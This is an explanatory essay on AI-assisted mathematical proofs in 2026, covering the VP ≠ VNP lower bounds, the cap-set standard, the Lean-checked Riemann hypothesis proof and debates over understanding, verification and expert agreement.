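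Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps for some fixed *c* > 0. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*, because a power such as *n*^10 equals 2^(10 log *n*) and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*. If *c* were 1, it would overtake *n*^10 only when *n* had more than 300 digits. The best known method takes roughly 2^*n* steps, which is still far more than either bound.

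### How the proof works

Lowengrub, who worked on the problem as a graduate student, reduces the argument to a theorem about graphs, which are dots joined by lines. Each line gets one of *q* colours, and each dot has a separate variable for each combination of colours on its lines, so a colouring of the graph selects one variable per dot. Multiplying the selected variables together and adding up these products over all colourings gives a formula. For a triangle, it is the formula behind multiplying *q* by *q* tables.

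A graph's balanced cut size is the smallest number of lines that can run between two groups of its dots when each group has at least a third of them. For a 500 by 500 grid, it is at least 500. By the theorem, if a graph's balanced cut size is β, the number of steps in any circuit for the graph's formula is at least *q*^(√β/2) divided by a number that depends only on the graph.

This is enough to separate VP from VNP. If they were equal, one fixed power, say the tenth, would limit the number of steps for every grid and every number of colours, because all the grid formulas belong to VNP. But for the 500 by 500 grid, √500/2 is about 11.2, so as *q* grows, the circuit needs more steps than the tenth power allows. A larger grid rules out a higher power in the same way. The hard part is proving the theorem about cuts, which uses new techniques that connect the algebra of multi-dimensional tables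 with ordinary geometry.

### Which barriers the proof got past

Nobody had established a barrier to proving VP ≠ VNP itself. Researchers had proposed algebraic counterparts of the barriers for P versus NP, but these were less firmly established. An algebraic version of natural proofs, proposed in 2017, depends on whether small circuits can produce polynomials that fool every simple algebraic test, and nobody had proved that they can. Other results ruled out narrower methods. In 2018 Klim Efremenko and three colleagues proved that a broad family of arguments based on the rank of a table (the number of its independent rows) cannot go far on closely related problems. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had started the Geometric Complexity Theory programme to separate the permanent from the determinant with advanced algebraic geometry. In 2016 Peter Bürgisser and two colleagues showed that the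 simplest kind of evidence its researchers were looking for does not exist.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof as using essentially no algebraic geometry. The proof splits the problem into two cases with a variant of Volker Strassen's theory for comparing multi-dimensional tables. A rank argument handles one case and diagonalization handles the other. The proof therefore uses more than rank, but that alone does not explain how it relates to the 2018 theorem.

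Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks diagonalization should let both proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier. A natural proof needs a property that most functions share, while diagonalization targets one function built for the purpose. He was less sure about relativization. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the release that there was probably an explanation of how the proofs avoid an algebraic version of the relativization barrier, but that he could not yet give it. A reader asked whether such a version exists. No one has yet settled how the proofs relate to relativization.

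In October, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many approximation problems are as hard as exact ones. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, complained that the paper cited earlier work without discussing why it could be used "despite impossibility results". Her remarks appeared on *Shtetl-Optimized*, the blog of her husband, Scott Aaronson. The theorem has a Lean certificate, so the argument must get around those results somehow, but readers still had to find out where.

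The barriers for P versus NP itself remain. Computational Complexity explains that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. One can test whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero by feeding it random numbers, because a nonzero polynomial almost never equals zero at a random point. The corresponding question for ordinary circuits is whether any input makes the output true, and if only one input does, random guessing may never find it. That question is NP-complete, so a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

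Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge told New Scientist that the new work goes far beyond earlier techniques but that its range needs further study. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford said P versus NP still needs new methods. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% because of the VP ≠ VNP result.

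Fortnow went further in Computational Complexity on 3 December. He does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", and he compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on a trip to the moon. A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months. He added that someone a few hundred years ago could have called the Kepler conjecture unprovable because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement of spheres. The barriers support Fortnow's view that familiar tools will not be enough, but they are poor evidence for his forecast because they do not indicate how long it will take to find a tool they do not rule out.

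### The cap-set problem

Gowers set the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem as the standard of surprise for AI. The card game Set illustrates the problem. Each of its 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards make a "set" if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The largest group of cards that contains no set has 20 cards.

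The cards in the game Set correspond to the points of a four-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction, and the sets are the grid's lines. A cap set is a collection of points in such a grid that contains no complete line. An *n*-dimensional grid has 3^*n* points, and the question was how large a cap set can be as *n* grows. In 1995 Roy Meshulam proved an upper bound of 2 × 3^*n*/*n*, and by 2012 others had improved it only slightly. The largest known cap sets grew roughly as 2.2^*n*.

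In May 2016 Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach solved a similar problem with four positions in each direction. Within weeks Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt independently adapted the method to three positions and showed that a cap set has at most about 2.756^*n* points. In 1,000 dimensions, this lowered the limit on the share of the grid a cap set can fill from one point in 500, under Meshulam's theorem, to less than one in 10³⁶.

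The proof takes only a few pages. In a version due to Tao, it goes as follows:

1. Label the three positions 0, 1 and 2, and keep only remainders after division by 3. Three points *x*, *y* and *z* form a line, or are all the same point, exactly when their coordinates add up to 0 in every direction.
2. For each direction, take 1 minus the square of that sum, and multiply the results together. The product is 1 if every sum is 0. Otherwise it is 0, because 1² and 2² both leave remainder 1.
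3. For points of a cap set, the product is 1 only when *x*, *y* and *z* are the same point. Its values form a three-dimensional table with 1s along the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.
4. Call a function of one point multiplied by a function of the other two a slice. If the cap set has *m* points, the table cannot be a sum of fewer than *m* slices.
5. Multiply out the product from step 2. Each term has total degree at most 2*n*, so its degree in at least one of the three points is at most 2*n*/3. Grouping the terms by that point gives at most 3*N* slices, where *N* is the number of ways to choose an exponent of 0, 1 or 2 for each direction with a total of at most 2*n*/3.

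A cap set therefore has at most 3*N* points. Exponents chosen at random add up to about *n*, and the chance of a total as low as 2*n*/3 shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, so *N* is far smaller than 3^*n*.

Within weeks, other mathematicians were using the method that solved the cap-set problem. Jacob Fox and László Miklós Lovász replaced an extremely weak estimate in a related theorem with a nearly exact one. Eric Naslund and Will Sawin applied the method to a problem of Erdős about families of sets. Jonah Blasiak and colleagues used it to establish a new barrier, showing that one family of proposed approaches to faster matrix multiplication could not reach an exponent of 2.

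### Which AI results come close

Of the AI results so far, VP ≠ VNP has the best claim to meet this standard. The proof replaced a lower bound barely above *n*² with one that exceeds every fixed power, and it did not follow the route laid out by the Geometric Complexity Theory programme. Lowengrub found "beautiful ideas" in it and could explain much of it to others within a week. The same framework produced the 9/4 exponent for multiplying matrices. A public project by samueleverett01, *bss-permanent-separations*, uses the permanent to separate classes of problems for machines that calculate with exact real numbers, but most of its text is AI-written. In 2016, quick follow-up papers showed that people had understood the method, but an AI system can now write such papers whether or not anyone understands the method behind them.

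The unit distance disproof and the non-sofic group also led quickly to further theorems. They were less surprising, because the nine mathematicians who examined the disproof saw a natural generalisation of Erdős's grid in it, and the non-sofic group strengthened a theorem from 2019. The Fourier transform results surprised people, but there is less evidence that their methods work elsewhere.

AI had made enormous progress on the Riemann hypothesis even before November. The nontrivial zeros lie in a strip whose edges are 1/2 away from the critical line, and mathematicians had never been able to prove that the zeros stay any fixed distance from those edges. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that by October 2026, AI had proved that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line. It is not yet clear whether the full proof contains a method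 as surprising and reusable as the one for cap sets.

Readers of *Navier-Stokes and Lean* argued over a similar standard in September. One wrote that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem without advancing the science. Another asked whether the same was true of Perelman, and a third replied that his techniques for controlling Ricci flow, a process that gradually evens out the curvature of a space, had found other uses.

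One objection to the cap-set test is that people can apply it only after seeing the proof. In April 2016, nobody could have said what method a solution would need. Hindsight can also undermine the standard. Zeev Dvir had solved a famous problem about finite grids in 2008 with a short argument about polynomials, so a critic could have described the cap-set proof as a known tool applied to a new problem. Critics now describe AI results in much the same way. Surprise also depends on what a particular expert had already tried.

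Experts could avoid some of this by writing down, before a problem is solved, what they think a solution would need. Fortnow has done so for P versus NP, replying to a reader of *Navier-Stokes and Lean* that a proof will have to be surprising because the usual tools won't work. The barriers to proving P ≠ NP also provide a test that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A reader can check whether any step of a proposed proof fails when every program is given an oracle. If none does, the proof is wrong.

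## Whether a proof nobody understands is a breakthrough

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and within a day several computer programs had checked every step. Three days after the release, Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true but not why, and they disagreed about whether such a result counts as a breakthrough.

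### What the hypothesis controls

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number *x*, roughly one whole number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so near a billion about one in 21 is prime. Suppose each number *x* were prime with probability 1/ln *x*. In Aaronson's version, the Riemann hypothesis is that the actual number of primes up to *n* differs from this model's prediction by at most about √*n*, apart from logarithmic factors. Up to a billion, the model predicts about 50,849,200 primes, and there are 50,847,534. The difference is about 1,700, while √*n* is about 31,600.

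Mathematicians have known since 1896 that the model's percentage error shrinks to 0, but they have not been able to rule out errors much larger than √*n*. The size of the errors depends on the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function. Each one adds a wave to the count of primes that grows about as fast as *n*^*a*, where *a* is the zero's real part. Any zero off the critical line has a mirror image on the other side, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, whose wave would grow faster than √*n*. The errors are therefore smallest if all the nontrivial zeros are on the line.

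### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis decades later, and he learned every tool he thought might help. According to his four-page announcement, he found a simpler "toy" problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered Claude towards the matching situation for the hypothesis itself. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude did the technical work in areas Alpöge did not know well, such as the theory of automorphic forms (functions with a lot of symmetry) for the larger groups that the proof needs. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

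Claude also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge said its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2. He thought the draft was unreadable and released only the Lean code, which contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and, according to Maier, no comments.

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford University, told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Conrad supervised the doctorate of Masullo, who wrote the rival human draft. Sutherland, who had compiled the code, called the result "an historic moment" (Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote the rules of its prize before AI could do such work, and its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute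 had not decided whether to award the prize (Forshaw (2026), *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

### The route of the proof

The overall plan is easier to follow than the code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps.

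The estimate concerns a weighted sum over the primes and their powers. The sum up to a number *y* includes a term ln *p* × (*y*/*n* − 1) for each power *n* of a prime *p* that is no larger than *y*. For *y* = 10, the terms for 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 add up to about 9.11. A smooth formula, *y* ln *y* − 1.577*y* + 1.838, gives about 9.09. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the sum always stays within about 0.046√*y* of the formula, which is 0.15 when *y* is 10.

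A zero with real part 0.6 would make the sum swing above and below the formula by amounts that grow like *y*^0.6. To rule out such a zero, it is enough to prove that the swings stay below a lower ceiling, such as *y*^0.55, throughout a long enough stretch of large numbers. The proof establishes such ceilings, with growth as close to √*y* as one likes, for suitable combinations of these sums. The stretches run from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), with *Y* as large as one likes. No zero can then lie to the right of the critical line, and because zeros come in mirror-image pairs, none can lie to the left.

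Most of the difficulty is in proving the ceiling. Alpöge's approach descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. To prove a limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial in which every solution was a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

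A polynomial's repeated roots are also roots of its derivative, but whole numbers have no derivative, so Stepanov's method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetition with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function for one group of symmetries into one for another group. The chain has about √*y* links, so a sum over primes up to a million needs about 1,000 of them. The proof of the ceiling also uses several large theories from modern number theory. Number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres.

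### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, probably at once. The 76,000-line version, less than 0.5% of the original length, followed within five days. Sernau's team also posted an edition of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be easier to read, according to Rubinstein.

The short version proves that most of the original code was unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that people understand the rest, because Claude helped to write the short version and it is still code. The accounts written for human readers show more clearly how much people understood. Rubinstein's guide derives the hypothesis from the ceiling, but the ceiling still rests on thirteen unproved statements. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a shorter derivation. It needs to control a sum over certain primes only on average,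 at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, but Holtz writes that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound this requires.

Both accounts therefore explain why a ceiling would prove the hypothesis but not why the ceiling holds, which is where the difficulty lies, according to the online guide.

### Why a breakthrough might need understanding

The best-known case for understanding is William Thurston's 1994 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston, a geometer, argued that mathematicians' job is to help people understand and think about mathematics, and that theorems are only part of how they do it. He observed that people who are new to computers may print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't want it. He thought that the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and that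 people who knew the theorem was true still wanted to understand it.

Thurston also said that a breakthrough "usually represents a new way of thinking", and that effective ways of thinking usually work on more than one problem. By this definition, a proof could settle a famous question and not yet be a breakthrough if nobody had learned a new way of thinking from it.

Thurston's last premise is that ideas do little good until other people absorb them, which he learned from his own work. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but his write-ups were dense and assumed a lot of background. Within a few years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it, although many approachable questions remained.

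*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often leave out the argument that provoked it. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example. His ideas inspired a whole field, but critics thought he had not written out enough of the proof. The Riemann proof has the opposite problem, because every step is written out but the main ideas are unexplained. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, complaining that Thurston had steered away from the importance of reliability and of a proof in the written record.

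Part of Thurston's essay is out of date. He wrote that formal proofs were out of reach for the time being, and that mathematics is reliable because people think carefully about ideas. Lean can now make proofs reliable without anyone thinking about the ideas, so protection from mistakes is no longer a reason to insist on understanding. Thurston's main reason still holds, because he saw understanding as the goal of mathematics.

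### Tao's five stages

Tao built on Thurston's view in his July 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. The written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), explains why mathematicians could once treat solved problems as a measure of progress in general. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which attracted other researchers, who trained students and wrote textbooks. An AI system can produce the solution without any of the rest, so the number of solved problems has become a worse measure just as companies have begun to compete on it.

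He divides problem solving into five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result enters the textbooks, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao uses the term "digestion" for the work of getting from a verified proof to the later stages. A first proof shows only that the result can be proved. The right proof puts the result in its natural generality and connects it to neighbouring results, so that students can learn it and researchers can apply it. Tao considers digestion the slowest and most valuable stage. He adds that AI systems also depend on it, because they learned mathematics from theories people had already digested.

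Tao also warns that polished writing can make a proof harder to digest. A human author may apologize for a step or write out a lemma with unusual care, which shows the reader where the difficulty was. An AI system may leave out these signs and present routine and difficult steps in the same way. The Riemann archive is an extreme case, since its uncommented code has none of these signs.

Three months before the Riemann proof appeared, Tao wrote that, as a rule of thumb, authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He said a proof that no human can explain "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". The Riemann proof passed the first two of his stages when Alpöge released it and the Lean community checked it, and work on the third began within days. At the end of the certificate on its blog, the Lean community said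 it looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), disagrees with Conrad's complaint about the release. He asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash because he did not understand all of it. Calegari argues that Conrad's attitude comes from a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it. He borrows Daniel Litt's image of the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book, and says that Alpöge found a book with a proof in it and took it off the shelf, so everyone can now try to read it. When a reader objected that this made Alpöge sound too passive, Calegari agreed and admitted that he did not know how to judge the achievement.

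If Tao's rule applied to any public release, Sernau, Rubinstein and Holtz could not have started work on the proof, and other number theorists would have gone on trying to prove something that Alpöge knew to be true. The rule makes more sense if it applies only to journals and credit. Authors could then release a checked proof at once and wait for the traditional honours until someone can explain it. Persiflage comes close to this position, since he excuses the early release partly because Alpöge was not claiming credit in the traditional sense.

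### Whether it is a proof at all

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, question the use of the word "proof". They argue that mathematicians value proofs because anyone with the training can work through one and see that the theorem is true, without taking another person's word for it. For this to work, a proof has to be intelligible, so that a person can grasp it, and shareable, so that one person can pass its ideas to another. A formal derivation needs neither quality, because a machine can check it.

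By that standard, someone who runs Lean on the Riemann code learns that the theorem is true but doesn't see why. They are still relying on the programs that did the checking rather than on their own reasoning.

Mathematicians often fall short of this standard. De Toffoli and Duede grant that published proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that researchers trust one another outside their own specialities. One of Persiflage's readers pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups although nobody understands the whole proof. This comparison helps Alpöge less than it seems to, because each part of the classification had an author who could explain it to a colleague, while Alpöge says that he has not mastered large parts of his own argument.

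If code establishes the Riemann hypothesis, number theorists may use it as a theorem whatever they call the code, and nobody can sensibly still treat it as an open question. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Yehuda Rav's 1999 argument that a proof contains far more knowledge than the theorem at the end of it. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the related problem that it is hard to say in what sense a community knows a result that nobody in it has read.

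### Why settling the question might be enough

People who already call the proof a breakthrough can point to its consequences. As Yates (2026) puts it in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The new proof removes that condition, and nobody needs to understand it to benefit from those results.

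For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers uses a condition that every prime satisfies for every base, a smaller number used in the calculation. A later refinement guarantees that any number *n* that is not prime fails for some base no larger than 2(ln *n*)², provided that the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions is true. Testing a 100-digit number then takes at most about 106,000 bases. The new proof covers these functions, so the guarantee is now a theorem. The practical gain is small, however, because three computer scientists in India found another fast test in 2002 that does not need the hypothesis.

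Some results remain conditional. The decimal for 1/7 repeats every six digits, the longest cycle possible for the prime 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that infinitely many primes have the longest possible cycle, but he assumed a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. The new theorems do not cover that family, though Alpöge expects to extend them.

An earlier result weakens the argument that the proof is a breakthrough because of its consequences. In October AI had already proved that the zeros are at most 3/8 from the critical line, which, according to Aaronson, carried most of the implications for number theory. That result limits the error in counting primes up to *n* to about *n*^(7/8), and the full hypothesis limits it to about √*n*. When *n* is 10²⁴, the limit drops from roughly 10²¹ to roughly 10¹². Many theorems don't need this much greater precision, only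 some fixed distance between the zeros and the edges of the strip.

A stronger argument is that mathematicians had already named the Riemann hypothesis as a major problem. David Hilbert put it on his list in 1900 and is supposed to have said that, if he woke after a thousand years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved it. After the unit distance disproof, experts could suggest that too few people had looked for a counterexample, but nobody can plausibly say this about the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of the best number theorists had failed to prove.

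Thurston's side can answer that mathematicians chose this problem partly because they expected its solution to bring new ideas. So its fame is a reason to hope for a new method, but not evidence that the proof contains one. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao expected in March 2026 that such a problem would need either a new kind of mathematics or a connection between previously unlinked fields. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to a chess computer's brute-force search and writes that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics. The use of theta lifts to imitate Stepanov's repeated roots looks like a new connection, but specialists will have to judge how new it is once they can follow the estimate.

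### Whether understanding will follow

The two sides would have little left to argue about if every checked proof soon received a good explanation. The same dispute had arisen in September over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports the view of the mathematician Scott Armstrong, which Gowers shares, that people will still understand proofs, but some weeks after they exist in full rather than before. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, asked why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems but stay incapable of explaining them. The essay replies that it does not assume this and asks only that mathematicians wait for an explanation before they accept a proof.

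Events in 2026 give some support to Armstrong's view. Tao explained the Jacobian counterexample two days after its announcement, and the first paper on the Navier–Stokes construction appeared nine days after OpenAI's. The Riemann code shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days. But the Jacobian and Navier–Stokes results were much shorter than the Riemann proof, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas behind that proof for themselves.

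Mathematicians may not find an explanation for a proof that nobody understands. Even the simpler proof of the four-colour theorem from the 1990s needed a computer. The Riemann proof seems more likely to be explained, because its difficulty lies in a chain of theory that number theorists partly know already, whereas the four-colour proof depends on checking many separate cases.

Digesting a proof also takes people who are willing to do it. The Riemann hypothesis attracted volunteers within hours, but Tao notes that the Erdős problems site has dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them. The opposite danger is that people leave a subject because they think someone else has finished it, as Thurston saw students do with foliations. Persiflage's verdict was "Now the work on RH can begin," and the crowd at Thorne's lecture suggests that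 people have not abandoned the Riemann hypothesis so far.

Accepting a proof can mean believing the theorem or honouring the people who proved it. When several independent programs have checked every step, mathematicians have no good reason to delay believing the theorem, but they do have good reason to delay prizes and textbook treatment. The Clay Mathematics Institute already requires a two-year wait for its prizes.

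### A breakthrough in what?

The proof is a breakthrough in what mathematicians know. It answers Riemann's 1859 question and also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, and this will stay true even if nobody ever finds a shorter argument. The October result takes away some of the practical gain, but the November proof is still the one that answered Riemann's question.

The proof may also be a breakthrough in method, but the evidence for that is still thin. The argument works for a whole family of functions, and Alpöge regards an earlier OpenAI argument as the same method without the repeated roots. Further theorems proved with the method would be weaker evidence than they used to be, because an AI system can apply a technique that no person understands. Better evidence would be a seminar in which a number theorist who had no part in the proof explains why the ceiling holds and what else the chain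 of theta lifts can do.

Judging AI capability does not require anyone to understand the proof, because the checked code is enough to show what the system produced. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. By mid-November Claude had proved it with Alpöge, and had done parts of the work that Alpöge could not follow. That is a breakthrough by any reasonable standard, although it was achieved by a model working with a specialist who had spent years preparing for this problem. Persiflage could not tell how much of Alpöge's success with AI came from skill in using the systems and how much from better models and more computing power.

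## Which experts judge, and what their agreement shows

According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-authored by Tao, Lean can remove the need to trust a referee on whether a proof is correct, but experts still have to judge whether the result is new or important. Anyone who wants that judgment has to decide which experts to ask and how much it means if they agree.

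### Who counts as an expert

The Mathematics Subject Classification, which journals use to sort papers, has 63 main areas and about 6,000 narrower topics. Most mathematicians are experts in only a few of these topics.

Even the nine mathematicians who assessed the unit distance disproof relied on one another's expertise. The number theorists among them could check the towers of number systems, but some depended on colleagues such as Alon to know how many good mathematicians had tried the problem and failed.

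Different questions about a result can call for different experts. Anyone who can follow every step of a proof can judge whether it is correct. Judging whether the result is new takes knowledge of the literature, including papers that few people still read. Those who tried the problem and failed know best how hard it was. The best judges of whether the answer matters may be people in another field who would use it.

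The relevant knowledge can be as narrow as a few papers. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński contributed a question about the symmetries of infinite structures to the second round of First Proof, and wrote that the answer had taken them several days. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a referee's remark that an expert who knew certain papers by Turetsky and others well enough could find it in a few hours.

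The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that if a geometer has good reasons to believe that a number theorist has good reasons to believe a theorem, then the geometer has good reasons to believe it too, even without being able to follow the proof. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If knowing a result required having all the evidence for it, nobody would know what the paper had found.

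An outsider who follows Hardwig's principle still needs reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. The expert's reputation is one, and agreement among experts is another.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they are competent and reach their views at least partly independently. Suppose a proof contains an error that a competent referee catches four times out of five. Three referees who work separately will all miss it in only 1 case in 125. If the second and third trust the first, all three will miss it in 1 case in 5, so three approvals are no stronger evidence than one. If the referees lack the background to see this kind of error, each may miss it nine times in ten, and even three working separately will then all miss it 73% of the time.

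ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made an error of this kind in one First Proof solution. The model cited a theorem as if the result held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of total probability zero. The whole difficulty of the problem was in those exceptions. All three specialist referees rejected the solution, and the organisers noted that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate.

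Mathematicians also influence one another's judgments. In 2009 Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos asked mathematicians how persuasive they found an informal argument that a run of a million 7s appears somewhere in the digits of π. Those told that Gowers wrote it found it more persuasive than those who saw no name. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that a famous name matters only when readers are already unsure about the argument. In a later experiment, Inglis and Andrew Aberdein found that mathematicians' opinions of a proof's beauty tend to conform to those of others. So when several experts praise an AI proof on the day a company announces it, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had written down a verdict alone.

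### How far mathematicians agree about a proof

In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis and three colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians a short calculus argument. The usual rule gives *x*^(*k*+1)/(*k*+1) as the integral of *x*^*k*, but it fails at *k* = −1 because it divides by zero. The argument subtracts a constant to get (*x*^(*k*+1) − 1)/(*k*+1), which approaches ln *x*, the correct integral of 1/*x*, as *k* approaches −1. For example, when *x* = 10 and *k* = −0.99, the formula gives 2.33, and ln 10 is 2.30.

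The proof uses, without justification, the claim that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which is true here but not in general. Of the 109 mathematicians, 27% judged the proof valid and 73% invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it.

The theorem is true and the argument needs no special knowledge, so the participants disagreed about how much a proof may leave out. They answered the survey alone, whereas in a seminar someone would have pointed out the missing step and the speaker would have filled it in. The study is therefore good evidence that mathematicians apply different standards, but poor evidence that they would keep disagreeing about whether a theorem holds.

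Mathematicians disagree more about the quality of a proof. In 2015 Inglis and Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and to rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The ratings fell into four largely separate groups: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Ratings of beauty had little to do with ratings of simplicity. When Inglis and Aberdein then asked more than a hundred mathematicians to rate the same proof, the mathematicians disagreed widely on all four.

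By contrast, *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Rentuya Sa and colleagues, 2024) found that British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates largely agreed when asked which of two mathematical objects was more beautiful. The difference in results may come from the method, because it is easier to compare two things than to score one on a scale. If so, an expert who says that one proof is deeper than another is more reliable than one who calls a single proof deep.

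### Heegner and Royen

In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a German schoolteacher and radio engineer with no university post, published a proof about number systems that include the square root of a negative number, −*d*. In some of these systems a number can be factored into primes in more than one way. With √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Carl Friedrich Gauss had conjectured in effect that factorisation is unique only when *d* is 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 or 163, and by 1934 mathematicians had proved that there was at most one other such value.

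Heegner showed that there was no other value. Specialists disregarded his proof because it drew on an old algebra textbook by Heinrich Weber that contained some unproved statements, which they thought left a gap. Heegner died in 1965, and Alan Baker and Harold Stark published accepted proofs within the next two years. In 1969 Stark showed that Heegner's argument was essentially right and the gap easy to fill. Bryan Birch, a number theorist who helped to revive Heegner's work, later wrote that by 1952 nobody was left who knew Weber's book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done. The specialists agreed, but they all had the same doubt and lacked the knowledge to test it.

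The obstacle for Thomas Royen's proof was instead that hardly anyone read it. Royen, a retired German statistician, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality in 2014, after experts had tried for decades. Suppose darts scatter in a bell curve around the centre of a board, and a circle and a rectangle are drawn around the same centre. If half the darts land in the circle and 60% land in the rectangle, then at least 30% land in both. The inequality extends this to any two shapes that have no dents and are symmetric about the centre, in any number of dimensions.

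Royen typed his proof in Microsoft Word, which few mathematicians use for papers, and published it in an obscure journal in India where he was on the editorial board. Quanta Magazine reported in 2017 that Bo'az Klartag, a leading expert, received it with two other supposed proofs, checked one of the others, found a mistake and put the rest aside for lack of time. Rafał Latała and Dariusz Matlak wrote out Royen's argument for specialists in 2015, but many people who worked on the problem did not hear of the proof until 2017.

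Klartag was competent, and his way of saving time was reasonable because most papers that look like Royen's are wrong. Royen's proof was short and his theorem is easy to state, so an author in his position today could avoid this problem by using an AI system to translate the proof into Lean. Lean helps less when experts cannot agree on what the argument is.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns sums of whole numbers with no common factor, such as 3 + 125 = 128. The primes that divide these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30. The largest number, 128, is about 30^1.43, and it is rare for the largest number to exceed the product by so much. The conjecture is that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.1, only finitely many sums have a largest number greater than the product raised to that exponent. Many other theorems would follow from it.

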